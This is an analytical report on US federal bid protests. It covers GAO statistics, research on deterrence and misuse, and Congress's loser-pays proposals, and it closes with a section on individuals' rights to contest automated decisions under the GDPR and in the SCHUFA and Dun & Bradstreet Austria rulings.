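GAO's totals exclude protests filed at the Court of Federal Claims or through agencies' own procedures. Protests at both GAO and the court grew between 2008 and 2016, but SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* found that protests at the court increased while GAO's filings fell for a second year.

Some of the decline at GAO may therefore be due to companies filing elsewhere. For example, a company that protests too late to get an automatic stay loses one of the main reasons to choose GAO. But adding the two totals would overstate the number of disputes, since the same dispute can appear in both.

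### What the numbers reveal about errors

The protests that GAO sustains are the clearest evidence of mistakes. In fiscal 2025, the most common ground for sustaining a protest was an unreasonable technical evaluation, followed by an unreasonable cost or price evaluation and the unreasonable rejection of a proposal. In 2023 and 2024, a flawed selection decision was among the three most common grounds instead of unreasonable rejection.

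Technical evaluation covers complaints about how officials rated a bid's quality, for instance if they marked a company down for leaving out a staffing plan that its proposal did include. A cost evaluation might be unreasonable because officials accepted a winner's labour costs without checking whether anyone would work for those wages. Wrongful rejection removes a bidder from the competition. A flawed selection decision is an error in the last step, when an official weighs the finalists' strengths against their prices.

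The list ranks the grounds but doesn't give the number of protests that succeeded on each, and it covers only 53 cases. If agencies tend to concede obvious mistakes and defend arguable ones, the mistakes in the sustained cases won't be typical of the mistakes agencies make. For example, clerical errors could be the most common fault in federal purchasing but rarely appear in the rulings, because any sensible agency would correct them within a week or two of a protest.

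About 820 other protests in 2025 ended in corrective action, and their outcomes are much harder to interpret because agencies don't have to give their reasons. An agency may have found a serious error. It may think its decision was sound but poorly documented, and would rather repeat the evaluation than defend it on that record. It may need the goods soon and expect a quick reassessment to take less time than a 100-day case, or it may have changed its mind about what it wants to buy. GAO counts all of these as relief for the protester, even though no one outside the agency has to find that it did something wrong.

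The 3% rate is a reasonably firm minimum for the share of protests involving real errors, since GAO examined those cases and explained its conclusions. The 52% rate is not a maximum, because there can also be real errors in protests that GAO denied for lack of prejudice or dismissed as late, and a poor choice made within the rules never counts as an error. Neither rate applies to contracts that nobody protested, because protested contracts are not a representative sample.

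Corrective action is still some evidence of error. Redoing an evaluation takes an agency time and may upset the company it first chose, so officials are unlikely to do it 800 times a year for no reason. If one purchasing office regularly took corrective action, that would be a good reason to inspect it, but an auditor would have to go through the office's files to find out what was going wrong.

### Who ends up with the contract

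A company values relief mostly as a way to win the contract, but GAO's statistics don't cover what happens after relief. There seems to be no published overall rate at which successful protesters go on to win the work. The effectiveness rate doesn't measure this. It includes ATP Gov's protest over satellite terminals, one of the 53 sustained in fiscal 2025, although the Air Force refused to reopen the award. Even when an agency does reopen a competition, the protester may lose again.

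Suppose, for illustration, that one in four successful protesters eventually gets the contract. A company with a 52% chance of relief would then have a 13% chance of getting the contract. If the contract would bring in $2 million in profit, that chance is worth $260,000 before legal costs, so the company could sensibly protest even though it probably wouldn't get the contract.

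## Do protests deter misconduct and improve purchasing?

Supporters of bid protests say they correct mistakes in particular purchases, make officials more careful, and discourage corruption. The evidence for correction is the most direct, because GAO's rulings identify specific mistakes and agencies almost always follow its recommendations. But a corrected purchase isn't necessarily a better one. In the ATP Gov case, applying the published rules would probably have meant paying $120 million more. There seems to be no study of whether successful protests improve the value the government gets.

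The claims that protests make officials more careful and deter corruption are mostly about purchases that nobody protested, where an official behaved better because somebody might have protested. These claims rest on a theory of how the threat of a protest affects officials.

### The official and the excluded bidder

In a 1991 law review article, *The Private Attorney General Meets Public Contract Law*, the economists Marshall, Meurer and Richard argued that protests correct improper awards and that the threat of a protest deters them. A private attorney general is someone who enforces the law for their own benefit, as a company does when it protests to win a contract. The three economists turned the argument into a formal model in *Curbing Agency Problems in the Procurement Process by Protest Oversight* (1994).

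In the model, an official chooses between holding a competition and buying directly from one company. A competition gets a lower price but has drawbacks, such as the work of running it and the expense of changing supplier. Sometimes these drawbacks justify buying directly. But the official is more inclined to buy directly than the government would like, perhaps to favour a particular company or because the official dislikes running tenders and doesn't care enough about the price. A company the official has shut out can protest to a board, but it doesn't know whether the official had a good reason.

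A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the threat of a protest can change an official's choice between holding a competition and buying directly. Suppose a competition would lower the price by $100,000, but changing supplier would cost $70,000. The competition would save the government $30,000, but the official would sacrifice $50,000 of the government's money to avoid it. Buying directly therefore seems $20,000 better to the official. Now suppose a direct purchase carries a 40% chance of a protest, which would cause the official as much trouble as losing $100,000. The expected trouble is equivalent to $40,000, which outweighs the $20,000 advantage, so the official holds the competition.

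An official whose bias is worth $90,000 would still buy directly despite the same threat. Yet the threat can also push an honest official into a needless competition. If changing supplier would cost $130,000, the government should buy directly and save $30,000, but even an official with no bias will hold a competition to avoid $40,000 of expected trouble. Marshall and colleagues call this overdeterrence. An agency can't easily fix it by adjusting the threat, because a threat strong enough to restrain the most biased officials will also deter honest ones from buying directly when they should.

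In the model, the chance of a protest depends on how much abuse companies expect. No company would pay to challenge a direct purchase if officials never abused such purchases, but officials could abuse them freely if no company ever protested. As a result, some abuse persists, and companies protest against some decisions that were justified.

Overdeterrence matters because competitions aren't always the best way to buy. Private companies, which spend their own money, often avoid them. *Private Enforcement of Procurement Rules* (Chong, Klien and Saussier, 2024) cites research showing that private builders in northern California used unrestricted open tenders for only 18% of their non-residential projects. Negotiating with one supplier lets the buyer and supplier exchange information before signing, which is valuable when a project is complex and hard to specify in advance.

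Melese (2020), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Bid Protests*, looks at the system from a bidder's side and is more pessimistic, concluding that protest rights can discourage both the integrity and the competition they are supposed to promote. To see how they could reduce competition, suppose four equally good companies bid for a contract worth $1 million in profit, so each can expect $250,000 on average. If protests only move the contract from one of the four to another, that average doesn't change, but bidding becomes less attractive because each company must also allow for legal costs, say $20,000, as either challenger or defender.

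If officials would otherwise reserve one contract in five for a favourite, an outsider's average drops to $200,000. A protest system that ended the favouritism would then be worth $50,000 to each outsider, more than it cost them. Whether protest rights attract bidders therefore depends on how much favouritism existed before and how much of it the threat of a protest removes.

### Why a working deterrent is hard to see

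The number of protests doesn't show whether they deter misconduct. Suppose an agency breaks the rules 100 times a year and companies challenge 10% of the violations, resulting in 10 protests. A reform then makes protesting more worthwhile, and companies start challenging half of all violations. If the agency doesn't change, there will be 50 protests. If it becomes so cautious that it breaks the rules only 10 times, there will be five. But the number would also fall from 10 to five if the agency still broke the rules 100 times and half the companies that used to protest had given up.

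When the European Commission reviewed the EU's Remedies Directive in 2017, it wrote that the number of complaints that would have arisen without the directive "cannot be reasonably estimated". It relied instead on surveys, consultations and a count of more than 50,000 first-instance decisions between 2009 and 2012. The count showed that companies used the system, but not how many violations the system had prevented.

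### Direct awards in Europe

A better approach is to measure the conduct that protests are supposed to deter. Chong and colleagues did this for direct awards, which are contracts that a public body gives to a chosen company without competition. They believe their study is the first causal test of the 1994 model. EU law allows direct awards only in limited cases, such as when an earlier tender received no offers or only one supplier can do the work. Before the 2007 reform of the directive, a company that lost out because of an illegal direct award could only claim damages, which are notoriously hard to prove. After the reform, it could have the contract declared ineffective and compete for the work in a new tender.

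Member states put the reform into effect between March 2009, in Romania, and July 2011, in Slovenia. Chong and colleagues used the buyers in countries that hadn't yet done so to estimate what would have happened elsewhere without the reform. Their data came from about 4 million contract notices published in 27 countries between 2006 and 2015, and 3% of the notices were direct awards. They divided public buyers into three groups by how often they had used direct awards before the reform.

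| Direct awards before the reform | Share of public buyers | Estimated average change in the share of direct awards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 86% | +0.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| 5% to 20% | 8% | −4.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Over 20% | 6% | −41.9 points |

The reform had no detectable effect on average across all buyers, but it seems to have had a very large effect among heavy users of direct awards. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since a buyer that seldom makes direct awards has few to give up. The result for heavy users held up under several other statistical methods, and the estimated fall was still 27 points when the economists combined the buyers in each country.

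The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate for heavy users grew over time and reached 67 percentage points in the last quarter measured. But these buyers had made only about half of their awards directly before the reform, so an effect that large implies that their use of direct awards would have risen steeply without the reform. Other methods gave estimates of 30 to more than 70 points for the end of the period.

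Part of the fall could also come from how the study sorted buyers. A buyer that happened to make unusually many direct awards in 2007 and 2008 would count as a heavy user, and would probably have made fewer in later years anyway. A buyer that happened to make none would probably have made a few later, and direct awards by light users did rise slightly. Chong and colleagues gave more weight to buyers with many contracts, which reduces the influence of chance but doesn't eliminate it. They also found no decline among heavy users in the year before the reform, which is good evidence that these buyers weren't already changing their habits. But it doesn't rule out chance, because the study sorted buyers using those same earlier years.

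Even if the whole effect is real, it shows only that buyers made fewer direct awards. Some of the awards they avoided may have been legal and sensible, which would be overdeterrence. The notices don't show which awards were sensible and which were abuses, and a buyer that illegally published no notice wouldn't appear in the data.

### Bribes

Direct awards make corruption easier. Chong and colleagues describe a study by Tran, based on one company's internal bribery records in Vietnam, which found that open auctions were less prone to corruption than direct awards. But an official who has to hold a competition can still rig it, for example by giving a favoured company high marks for quality, so a fall in direct awards is only indirect evidence of a fall in bribery.

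The broadest evidence on bribery itself comes from *Deterring Kickbacks and Encouraging Entry in Public Procurement Markets* (Knack, Biletska and Kacker, 2019), which combined survey answers from 34,000 firms in 90 developing countries with assessments of each country's purchasing system. Firms reported paying less in kickbacks in countries where companies could complain to an effective and independent body. The pattern held after many statistical controls, but Knack and colleagues could not rule out another cause. For instance, a country with honest courts and a free press is likely to have both a good complaints body and fewer bribes, even if the complaints body does little to prevent them.

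There is a stronger case for inspections as a deterrent than for protests. Chong and colleagues cite work by Di Tella and Schargrodsky and by Olken that offers some empirical evidence that more government audits and monitoring reduce corruption. A losing bidder is also badly placed to discover a bribe, because it sees the scores and the reasons but not the payment. It may still get the award overturned if the bribed official had to write something unreasonable to justify the result, which would undo the effect of the corruption without exposing it.

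### What fear does to an evaluation

Nobody seems to have measured whether officials make fewer mistakes because they fear protests. Hawkins, Yoder and Gravier (2016) studied that fear in *Federal bid protests* by interviewing contracting staff and then surveying 350 of them. Staff who feared protests more also reported longer preparation times, higher administrative costs and less authority for the contracting officer. They were more likely to say that the agency had used an unsuitable method to choose the winner, and that it had compromised the technical evaluation. An evaluator might compromise it by giving two bids the same safe rating when one is clearly better. Compromised evaluations were associated with worse contractor performance.

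These answers suggest that fear makes officials defensive, but not necessarily more careful. They don't prove it, because the same people reported both the fear and its supposed effects. A rushed and complicated purchase could make an official afraid of a protest and also turn out badly, without the fear causing the bad result. In an earlier presentation of the research, *Antecedents And Consequences Of Federal Bid Protests*, Hawkins, Gravier and Yoder (2015) said that much of the existing evidence on the indirect effects of protests was anecdotal, and that nobody tracked the transaction costs. Their results suggest a fairly cheap remedy for agencies. Staff who had enough time to prepare, or more experience of choosing contractors, were less afraid, so an agency could reduce defensive behaviour without taking away anyone's right to protest.

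Care and defensiveness are hardest to tell apart in written justifications. Steven Kelman, who was in charge of federal procurement policy for part of the 1990s, argued that agencies used to choose the wrong vendor, against their own judgement, because they thought a heavily documented decision would survive a protest. Route Fifty's *Bid protests, while unpopular, benefit the process* (1999) called this claim odd, arguing that in a rational selection "the decision that can be documented is the right one".

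That reply works well when officials can state in advance what they care about. If they value a supplier's speed in fixing faults, they can make past repair times a criterion and record them. It works less well for things that experienced buyers notice but can't easily score, such as a sales team that avoids hard questions. An official who expects to defend every rating before GAO has good reason to leave that impression out. Leaving it out also protects bidders from an official who just dislikes them, so excluding prejudice probably means losing some useful judgement.

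### When winning a protest costs future work

The theory assumes that a company with a good case has enough to gain from protesting. But Canayaz, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2025), in *Choose Your Battles Wisely*, found that companies that win protests later receive fewer and less valuable government contracts, and that agencies cancel more of those companies' existing contracts.

The effect of protests is hard to study because good companies may be better both at protesting and at winning contracts. In a simple comparison, successful protesters received more work afterwards. To separate the effect of winning a protest from the quality of the company, Canayaz and colleagues used power cuts near companies' headquarters around the filing deadline. A power cut makes it harder to file a good protest on time but shouldn't otherwise affect the company's chances of government work years later. In their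 2019 draft, they used data on protests filed at GAO between 2005 and 2016 and compared companies that had protested the same contract. They estimated that a successful protest, defined as one that led to corrective action, reduced a company's chance of winning a contract from the agency involved by 68% over the next four years.

Power cuts outside the few days before filing had no such connection with protest outcomes, which supports the method. But the estimate depends on the protests whose result a power cut could change, and these may not be typical, since a company that leaves its filing to the last two days may differ from one that was ready a week earlier. The method also turned a positive association into a large negative effect, which is surprising. The study is good evidence that retaliation, or at least avoidance, occurs, but weaker evidence of how much.

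A penalty of roughly that size would change a company's decision. Suppose a company has a 52% chance of relief and an expected gain of $260,000 from protesting, and also expects to earn $200,000 a year from the same agency, or $800,000 over four years. If a successful protest destroys 68% of that income, the company's expected loss is about $283,000, which exceeds its expected gain, so it would do better not to protest. Protests would then be rarest among established suppliers, who may know the most about how an agency behaves.

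### Gordon's defence and Edwards's reply

Daniel Gordon, who led GAO's protest office and later ran federal procurement policy in the Obama administration, made the best-known case that the benefits of protests outweigh their drawbacks. In *Bid Protests* (2013), he argued that critics exaggerate the drawbacks. GAO's way of counting makes protests look more numerous and more successful than they are, the automatic stay rarely lasts its full term, and companies that win at GAO generally don't get the disputed contract. According to Washington Technology's *Are bid protest fears overblown?* (2013), Gordon found that GAO decides most protests within 30 days. Long delays come when GAO sustains a protest and the agency has to reopen the competition, and Gordon considered these delays justified because the agency had broken the rules.

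Gordon set five benefits against these costs. Protests hold agencies to account cheaply, give bidders confidence that the system is honest, give the public the same confidence, make government decisions more transparent, and protect officials from pressure. For example, an official whose superior wants to favour a friend's company can answer that a rival would protest and win.

Research in Uganda supports part of the argument about bidders' confidence. Colonnelli, Loiacono and colleagues (2024) ran two randomised trials with the national procurement and anti-corruption agency. Giving firms prompt information about government tenders for two years did not lead more of them to take part. Correcting firms' mistaken beliefs about the integrity of public bodies, using audit results and other firms' opinions, did increase participation. A reputation for honesty can therefore attract bidders, but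 the trials did not test whether a right to protest creates that reputation.

The most forceful reply to Gordon comes from Vernon Edwards in *Postscript*, a June 2024 article in a newsletter for procurement lawyers. Edwards objects that Gordon never estimated the costs or valued the benefits, so Gordon could not have known which was larger. Edwards knew of no proper estimate of the total cost, but he guesses that the whole system costs more than $100 million a year, counting litigation, administration, disruption to agencies and expense to industry. That is about $49,000 for each case filed in fiscal 2023. Canayaz and colleagues checked a handful of cases and put the average cost of a GAO protest to the company at less than $50,000.

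But even several times Edwards's $100 million would be small compared with the more than $700 billion the federal government spends on procurement each year. A system that cost $100 million would pay for itself if it improved the value of federal purchases by one part in 7,000. If fear of protests instead made purchases worse by a tenth of one percent, the harm would be $700 million, and the legal bills would hardly matter. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how protests affect purchases that nobody challenges, which neither Gordon nor Edwards measured.

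Edwards also cites delay and fear. A few very large purchases face repeated challenges. The Pentagon cancelled its JEDI cloud-computing contract in 2021 after years of litigation, when officials concluded that the system would be out of date as soon as it came into use. Gordon had told contracting officers not to worry because protests are rare. Edwards answers that tornadoes are rare too, and that officials consider the damage a protest could do as well as the odds of one. He adds that Congress intended protests to frighten officials, because they wouldn't deter misconduct otherwise. A defender of protests therefore can't claim both that they deter misconduct and that officials have no reason to fear them.

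Edwards is most specific about the harm to negotiation. He argues that GAO's decisions about what officials may discuss with bidders are so complicated that officials have almost stopped bargaining with them. If so, the government loses the exchange of information that makes private buyers want to negotiate. Edwards gives no figures, but his claim is consistent with the survey by Hawkins and colleagues.

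Edwards would abolish protests against awards. If an agency broke the rules, a losing bidder could recover the cost of preparing its bid, but it could not stop the contract or get another chance to win it. This would end the delays and probably much of the fear. It would also remove most of a company's reason to complain, and a company that an agency shut out before the bidding would have no bid costs to recover. Europe had a similar arrangement before its reform. Companies that lost out to direct awards could sue only for damages, and the heaviest users of direct awards gave out about half of their contracts without competition.

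## How are protests misused, and what restrains it?

A protest can be profitable even when the agency has done nothing wrong and the protester expects to lose. The stay keeps an existing supplier at work, delays a rival and gives the winner a reason to pay the protester to withdraw.

### Incumbents and the stay

An agency that is changing suppliers usually still needs the work done while GAO considers a protest. It may extend the old contract or give the current supplier, the incumbent, a temporary "bridge" contract. An incumbent that loses the new competition can therefore keep earning by protesting.

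Suppose the old contract brings in $24 million a year at a profit margin of 12%, the low end of the range GAO cites for firm-fixed-price contracts. The table uses a legal cost of $50,000, the upper limit of Canayaz and colleagues' estimate, and shows three lengths of protest.

| Length of protest | Revenue | Profit | Profit after $50,000 in legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days (average if it ends before the agency files its report) | $1.5 million | $181,000 | $131,000 |
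| 78 days (average if it goes further) | $5.1 million | $615,000 | $565,000 |
| 100 days (GAO's limit) | $6.6 million | $789,000 | $739,000 |

A company with no case would net $739,000 if it could keep the protest going for 100 days. A protest that long would cover its legal bill on any contract worth more than about $1.5 million a year. The gain is smaller if the company could have put its staff on other profitable work, or if the agency resents the delay and buys less from it later. An agency can also override the stay, but according to Pillsbury the Pentagon did so in under 2% of cases.

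Pentagon staff interviewed by Arena and colleagues commonly believed that losing incumbents were especially likely to protest, either to earn revenue from a bridge contract or to gain time to move their workforce. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports the same perception in the market but does not endorse it.

In a sample of protests over defence task orders from fiscal 2015 and 2016, incumbents got relief 71% of the time and other companies 42%, so the outcomes don't suggest that incumbents mostly file hopeless claims. GAO suggests that incumbents may find more real problems, which is plausible because they know the work and what it should cost. But a company can have a good case and also want the delay. Relief often means that the agency repeats its evaluation, so a successful protest can keep the incumbent in place for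 longer than a failed one. We therefore can't tell from the 71% how many incumbents would have protested without the stay.

### Delay and information

A company that isn't the incumbent earns nothing from the stay but may still want to hurt the winner, who may have to pay for idle staff, subcontractors and equipment. According to GAO, the winner often keeps its profit because the agency can generally move the contract's dates to let it perform the full term. But three months without income can leave a small company short of cash.

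A protest is a poor way to learn a competitor's strategy. Only lawyers under a protective order see the winner's proposal, and the agency can leave out evaluation papers on anything the protester didn't challenge. GAO also dismisses speculative claims, saying its procedures don't permit a "fishing expedition".

Companies also protest to find out why they lost, which is a more innocent motive and probably a more common one. If fuller debriefings explain much of the fall in defence protests, many companies had been protesting to get an explanation that the agency could simply have given them.

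### Paying a rival to withdraw

A winner that loses money every week the contract is on hold may prefer to pay the protester to withdraw. Marshall, Meurer and Richard showed in 1994 that such settlements can support collusion because they reward a company for losing.

Suppose two companies could each do a job for $10 million. If they compete hard, the price falls to about $10 million. But if both know that the loser will protest and the winner will pay it $400,000 to withdraw, losing is worth $400,000. Neither company will then undercut the other unless winning is worth at least as much. The winner also has to recover the $400,000 it pays out, so the price settles at about $10.8 million. Each company makes $400,000, and the government pays about $800,000 more than it would have if they had competed hard.

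The companies don't need to agree on prices beforehand, and the payment looks like a legal settlement. But the protest has to last long enough that paying to end it is worthwhile. If GAO would dismiss a baseless claim within three weeks, the winner has little reason to pay $400,000 to end it sooner.

No one seems to have published a count of these payments. Arena and colleagues separated out the protests that companies withdrew without corrective action. That group would include such deals, but also protests by companies that read the agency's record and realised they would lose.

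### Repeat filers

In August 2016, GAO barred the company Latvian Connection from filing protests for a year, after the company submitted 150 in less than 11 months. Those protests were about 5% of all the cases GAO received in fiscal 2016.

The biggest defence contractors are not the main repeat filers, although critics had accused them of clogging the system. Capaccio (2018), in *RAND reviews Pentagon purchase protests by Boeing and others*, reports that the top 11 contractors filed relatively few protests between fiscal 2008 and 2016. Arena and colleagues found that those 11 companies brought only ten cases in the Court of Federal Claims over nine years, and that L3 Technologies brought seven of the ten.

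A company can also challenge the same award twice, first at GAO and then in court. By the end of the period, the case summaries for about 70% of defence protests in court mentioned GAO, which suggests that most had gone to GAO first. These second attempts succeeded as often as other protests in court, which is some evidence that they were not simply harassment.

### Are most protests frivolous?

The 52% effectiveness rate makes it hard to argue that most protests are frivolous. Even if every failed protest were frivolous, those would make up only 48% of the total, and GAO took many of them seriously enough to rule on them. Frivolous protests could be a majority only if agencies also gave in to a fair number of empty claims, as some may do to save time.

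In the summary of their study, Arena and colleagues conclude from the steady effectiveness rate that companies are "not likely to protest without merit", but in a later chapter they conclude only that companies had become neither more nor less likely to do so. Their evidence supports only the second conclusion, because the rate would have been just as steady if a third of protests had been frivolous in both 2008 and 2016.

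The same data suggest that inexperience accounts for many weak protests. Small businesses filed more than half of the defence protests at GAO, and their protests were less likely to bring relief and more likely to be legally insufficient. In court, where a company must have a lawyer, small businesses did as well as large ones. This may be because only those with strong cases went to court. But if the lawyers made the difference, better legal advice would prevent many weak protests without penalising anyone. Arena and colleagues suggested offering small businesses legal help with filing, or requiring them to use a lawyer.

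Officials who run large programmes have good reason to think protests are common, because companies protest large procurements far more often than average. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, companies protested 2.1% of defence procurements worth $5 million to $10 million, but 7.4% of those worth more than $1 billion, according to GAO. Crowell & Moring's *Study Rebuts Bid Protest Concerns but May Not Halt Critics* (2018) reports RAND's view that much of the belief that companies abuse protests comes from a lack of trust between agencies and protesters.

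### Deadlines, evidence and fees

The simplest restraint is to end weak protests quickly, and half of the defence protests that Arena and colleagues studied ended within 30 days. The 10-day filing deadline also stops a company from holding back a complaint to use later.

GAO requires evidence for protest claims, which helps it dismiss some of them early, and it tightened this requirement in July 2025. Its earlier decisions had required "either allegations or evidence", but also held that bare allegations weren't enough. One trade or professional group complained that protesters didn't know what standard they had to meet. Prince, Pachter and colleagues (2025) warned in *GAO Section 885 Response* that GAO's proposed changes might undercut the protest process. The stricter standard is also a poor way to screen out tactical protests, because an incumbent knows the programme well enough to write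 a plausible complaint, while an outsider given a vague debriefing may not.

The $500 filing fee, up from $350 in 2018, is trivial to an incumbent with $739,000 at stake. It doesn't seem to have deterred small businesses either, since they filed between 62% and 73% of protests in each year after the fee began.

Limits on who may protest, and about what, reduce the number of cases but don't screen them for merit. Congress raised the minimum value at which a company can protest a defence task order from $10 million to $25 million, and then to $35 million in the fiscal 2025 defence act. Yet protests over task orders brought relief slightly more often than other protests, and Arena and colleagues advised caution about restricting them. GAO also generally can't hear protests about "other transaction" agreements, a type of defence deal that isn't legally a procurement contract. Spending on these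 agreements rose from $11.0 billion in fiscal 2022 to $18.4 billion in fiscal 2024.

GAO has few ways to punish a company that gets past these limits. It can suspend an abusive filer, as it did with Latvian Connection, and could suspend one that keeps citing invented legal decisions. It can't impose a fine, because the law lets it only recommend action to federal agencies. GAO has told Congress that it doesn't want more authority.

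### Making losers pay

Congress has nevertheless tried several times to make losing protesters pay. Section 827 of the fiscal 2018 defence act ordered a pilot scheme in which companies with annual revenue above $250 million would repay the Pentagon's costs if GAO denied their protests in a written opinion. A company would have paid nothing if its claim was so weak that GAO dismissed it, or if it withdrew its protest after seeing the record.

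Congress repealed the pilot in the fiscal 2021 act, before the Pentagon had collected any money, and asked for another study. Yukins, Drabkin and colleagues (2022) found in *DOD Bid Protests* that none of the defence agencies that responded analysed the time they spent preventing or answering protests. Without that analysis, the agencies would have struggled to work out what a losing company owed.

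The House soon revived the idea, putting a new pilot in its version of the fiscal 2024 act, according to Inside Government Contracts' *NDAA Increases Threshold for Task Order Protests and Directs Another Study* (2024). Section 885 of the fiscal 2025 act then required GAO to design a system in which an unsuccessful protester would pay the government's costs and the winner's lost profits, using standard charges based on averages.

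GAO replied on July 14, 2025, that it couldn't calculate such charges because the Pentagon doesn't track what protests cost and GAO couldn't find reliable figures for lost profits. It also thought standard charges were a bad idea, because the cost of handling a protest depends more on the number and difficulty of the issues than on the contract's value, and a standard payment for lost profit would overcompensate a winner who had only been delayed. If protesters had to repay GAO's costs, GAO would appear to have a financial reason to rule against them. Greenberg Traurig's *GAO Reaffirms Support for Existing Bid Protest Process* describes a House hearing on these proposals eight days later.

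In case Congress went ahead anyway, GAO offered two narrower options. The first would let the Pentagon recover the profit an incumbent made while pursuing a protest that had no reasonable basis. The second would let GAO recommend that a company that filed a baseless protest repay the Pentagon and the winner for their proven costs. Pentagon officials told GAO that the first option would cost more than it was worth and might discourage companies from bidding. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth supported a power to recoup or withhold an incumbent's profit or fee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop*.

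The House's first version of section 875 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act would have made incumbents give up their profits if GAO dismissed their protests, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026). Congress passed a milder version, which became law on December 18, 2025. It lets the Pentagon withhold up to 5% of its payments to an incumbent under a bridge contract or extension that results from the incumbent's protest. Harrison explains in *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA* (2026) that the company forfeits this money only if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis. The section doesn't cover protests in court or to the agency itself, or any civilian purchase.

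For the incumbent with the $24 million contract, the penalty of 5% of revenue over 23 days would be $76,000. If GAO then dismissed its protest as baseless, the company would still be a little over $55,000 ahead. The penalty would remove the whole profit only if the margin were 5% or less. The incumbent could do better by filing a claim just strong enough to avoid dismissal. It would probably get a longer stay, and it should recover the withheld money even if it lost.

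The section's effect depends largely on how the Pentagon applies it. Venable (2025) notes that the act doesn't specify when withholding is mandatory. The Pentagon had until about June 16, 2026, to issue a rule. Harrison hoped the rule would also settle what happens when GAO dismisses some of a company's arguments and sustains another. Congress can revisit the subject in each year's defence act. Committees reported the Senate and House bills, both titled *To authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027 for military activities*, on June 15, 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

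### Whom a penalty would deter

The argument for making losers pay is that protests impose costs on others. A protester pays its own lawyers, but the agency has to defend the award and arrange a bridge contract, and the winner has to keep its staff waiting. A company may therefore protest with a 5% chance of success when it wouldn't if it had to cover everyone's costs. The Pentagon and the White House budget office still want losers to pay, according to Bloomberg Government.

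GAO objects that penalties would deter good protests too. Companies that can't afford to challenge unfair treatment may stop bidding, and those that continue may raise their prices to cover the risk. Some disputes would move to court, where defence protests took an average of 133 days in RAND's data, compared with 41 at GAO. Every request for payment would also create a second dispute over whether the protest had been reasonable and what it had cost.

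Small businesses filed more than 60% of protests between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and a flat penalty would be hardest on them. Suppose a small company can spend $50,000 on a protest that has an even chance of winning it a contract worth $300,000 in profit. On average it gains $100,000. A $200,000 penalty for losing would wipe out that gain, since the company would have to pay it half the time. Deterring the incumbent who is stalling for 100 days would take a penalty of at least $739,000, which would also deter the small company, even though it has a much better case.

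Congress could exempt small businesses, as the 2018 pilot would have done by covering only companies with revenue above $250 million. GAO expects an exemption to cause disputes over which companies qualify, because it generally relies on what protesters report about their own size. Taking back the profit an incumbent earns during the stay is better targeted, because the penalty grows with the incumbent's gain and a company that wasn't doing the work owes nothing. But under GAO's proposal and section 875, an incumbent with a reasonable claim but little hope of winning can still protest for the delay and keep what it earns.

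## What rights do people have to contest an automated decision?

A company that loses a federal contract can protest the award whether or not officials used an AI model to rate the bids, but someone who loses a job, a loan or a benefit has no such general right. Their options depend on where they live, who made the decision and, often, how much a human was involved.

### The argument for a right to contest AI

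In 2021, American proposals for regulating AI mostly dealt with whole systems, through audits and impact assessments, and gave individuals no appeal. That year, the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those of private companies. They based it on due process, the principle that people should get notice and a fair hearing when an authority decides something important about them. Due process helps catch mistakes, and its defenders also value it for restraining arbitrary power and letting people speak for themselves.

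The right to contest an automated decision faces serious objections. Hearings could use up the savings from automation, and a reviewer who trusts the machine too much may just confirm its answer. Kaminski and Urban concluded that the right was still worth having, but that its value would depend on its design.

They sorted existing procedures by two features. Some laws set out the procedure in detailed rules, while others give only a general standard. And some laws only let people complain, while others also give them a substantive right, such as the right not to pay for goods that never arrived. Each combination has a working example:

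| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US takedown system for online copyright claims | US law on disputed credit card charges |
| General standard | EU right to contest automated decisions | EU "right to be forgotten" by search engines |

The credit card law is the closest to a bid protest. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount and the company can't try to collect it. This pause works much like the automatic stay, but private companies handle the disputes themselves, and in very large numbers.

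### The GDPR

The EU's right to contest comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions, including contractual necessity and explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on either of those exceptions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a national or EU law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

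The organisation reviews its own decision, and the reviewer can be a close colleague of whoever runs the system. It has a month to respond to a request, or three months if the request is complex. The GDPR doesn't suspend the decision during the review or specify when a challenge should succeed. If the organisation rejects the challenge or doesn't respond, the person can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. The authority can order the organisation to comply and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a court can award compensation.

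The word "solely" is a possible loophole, because a bank can have an employee sign off on whatever a credit agency's score suggests. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the lender didn't know how the score was produced and the agency, which did know, wouldn't have to explain it.

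*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) dealt with what a person may learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied, so that they could understand which of their data it had used and how. A bare formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be.

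If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer sees. The ruling doesn't provide for a protective order like GAO's, which would let the customer's lawyer see the information.

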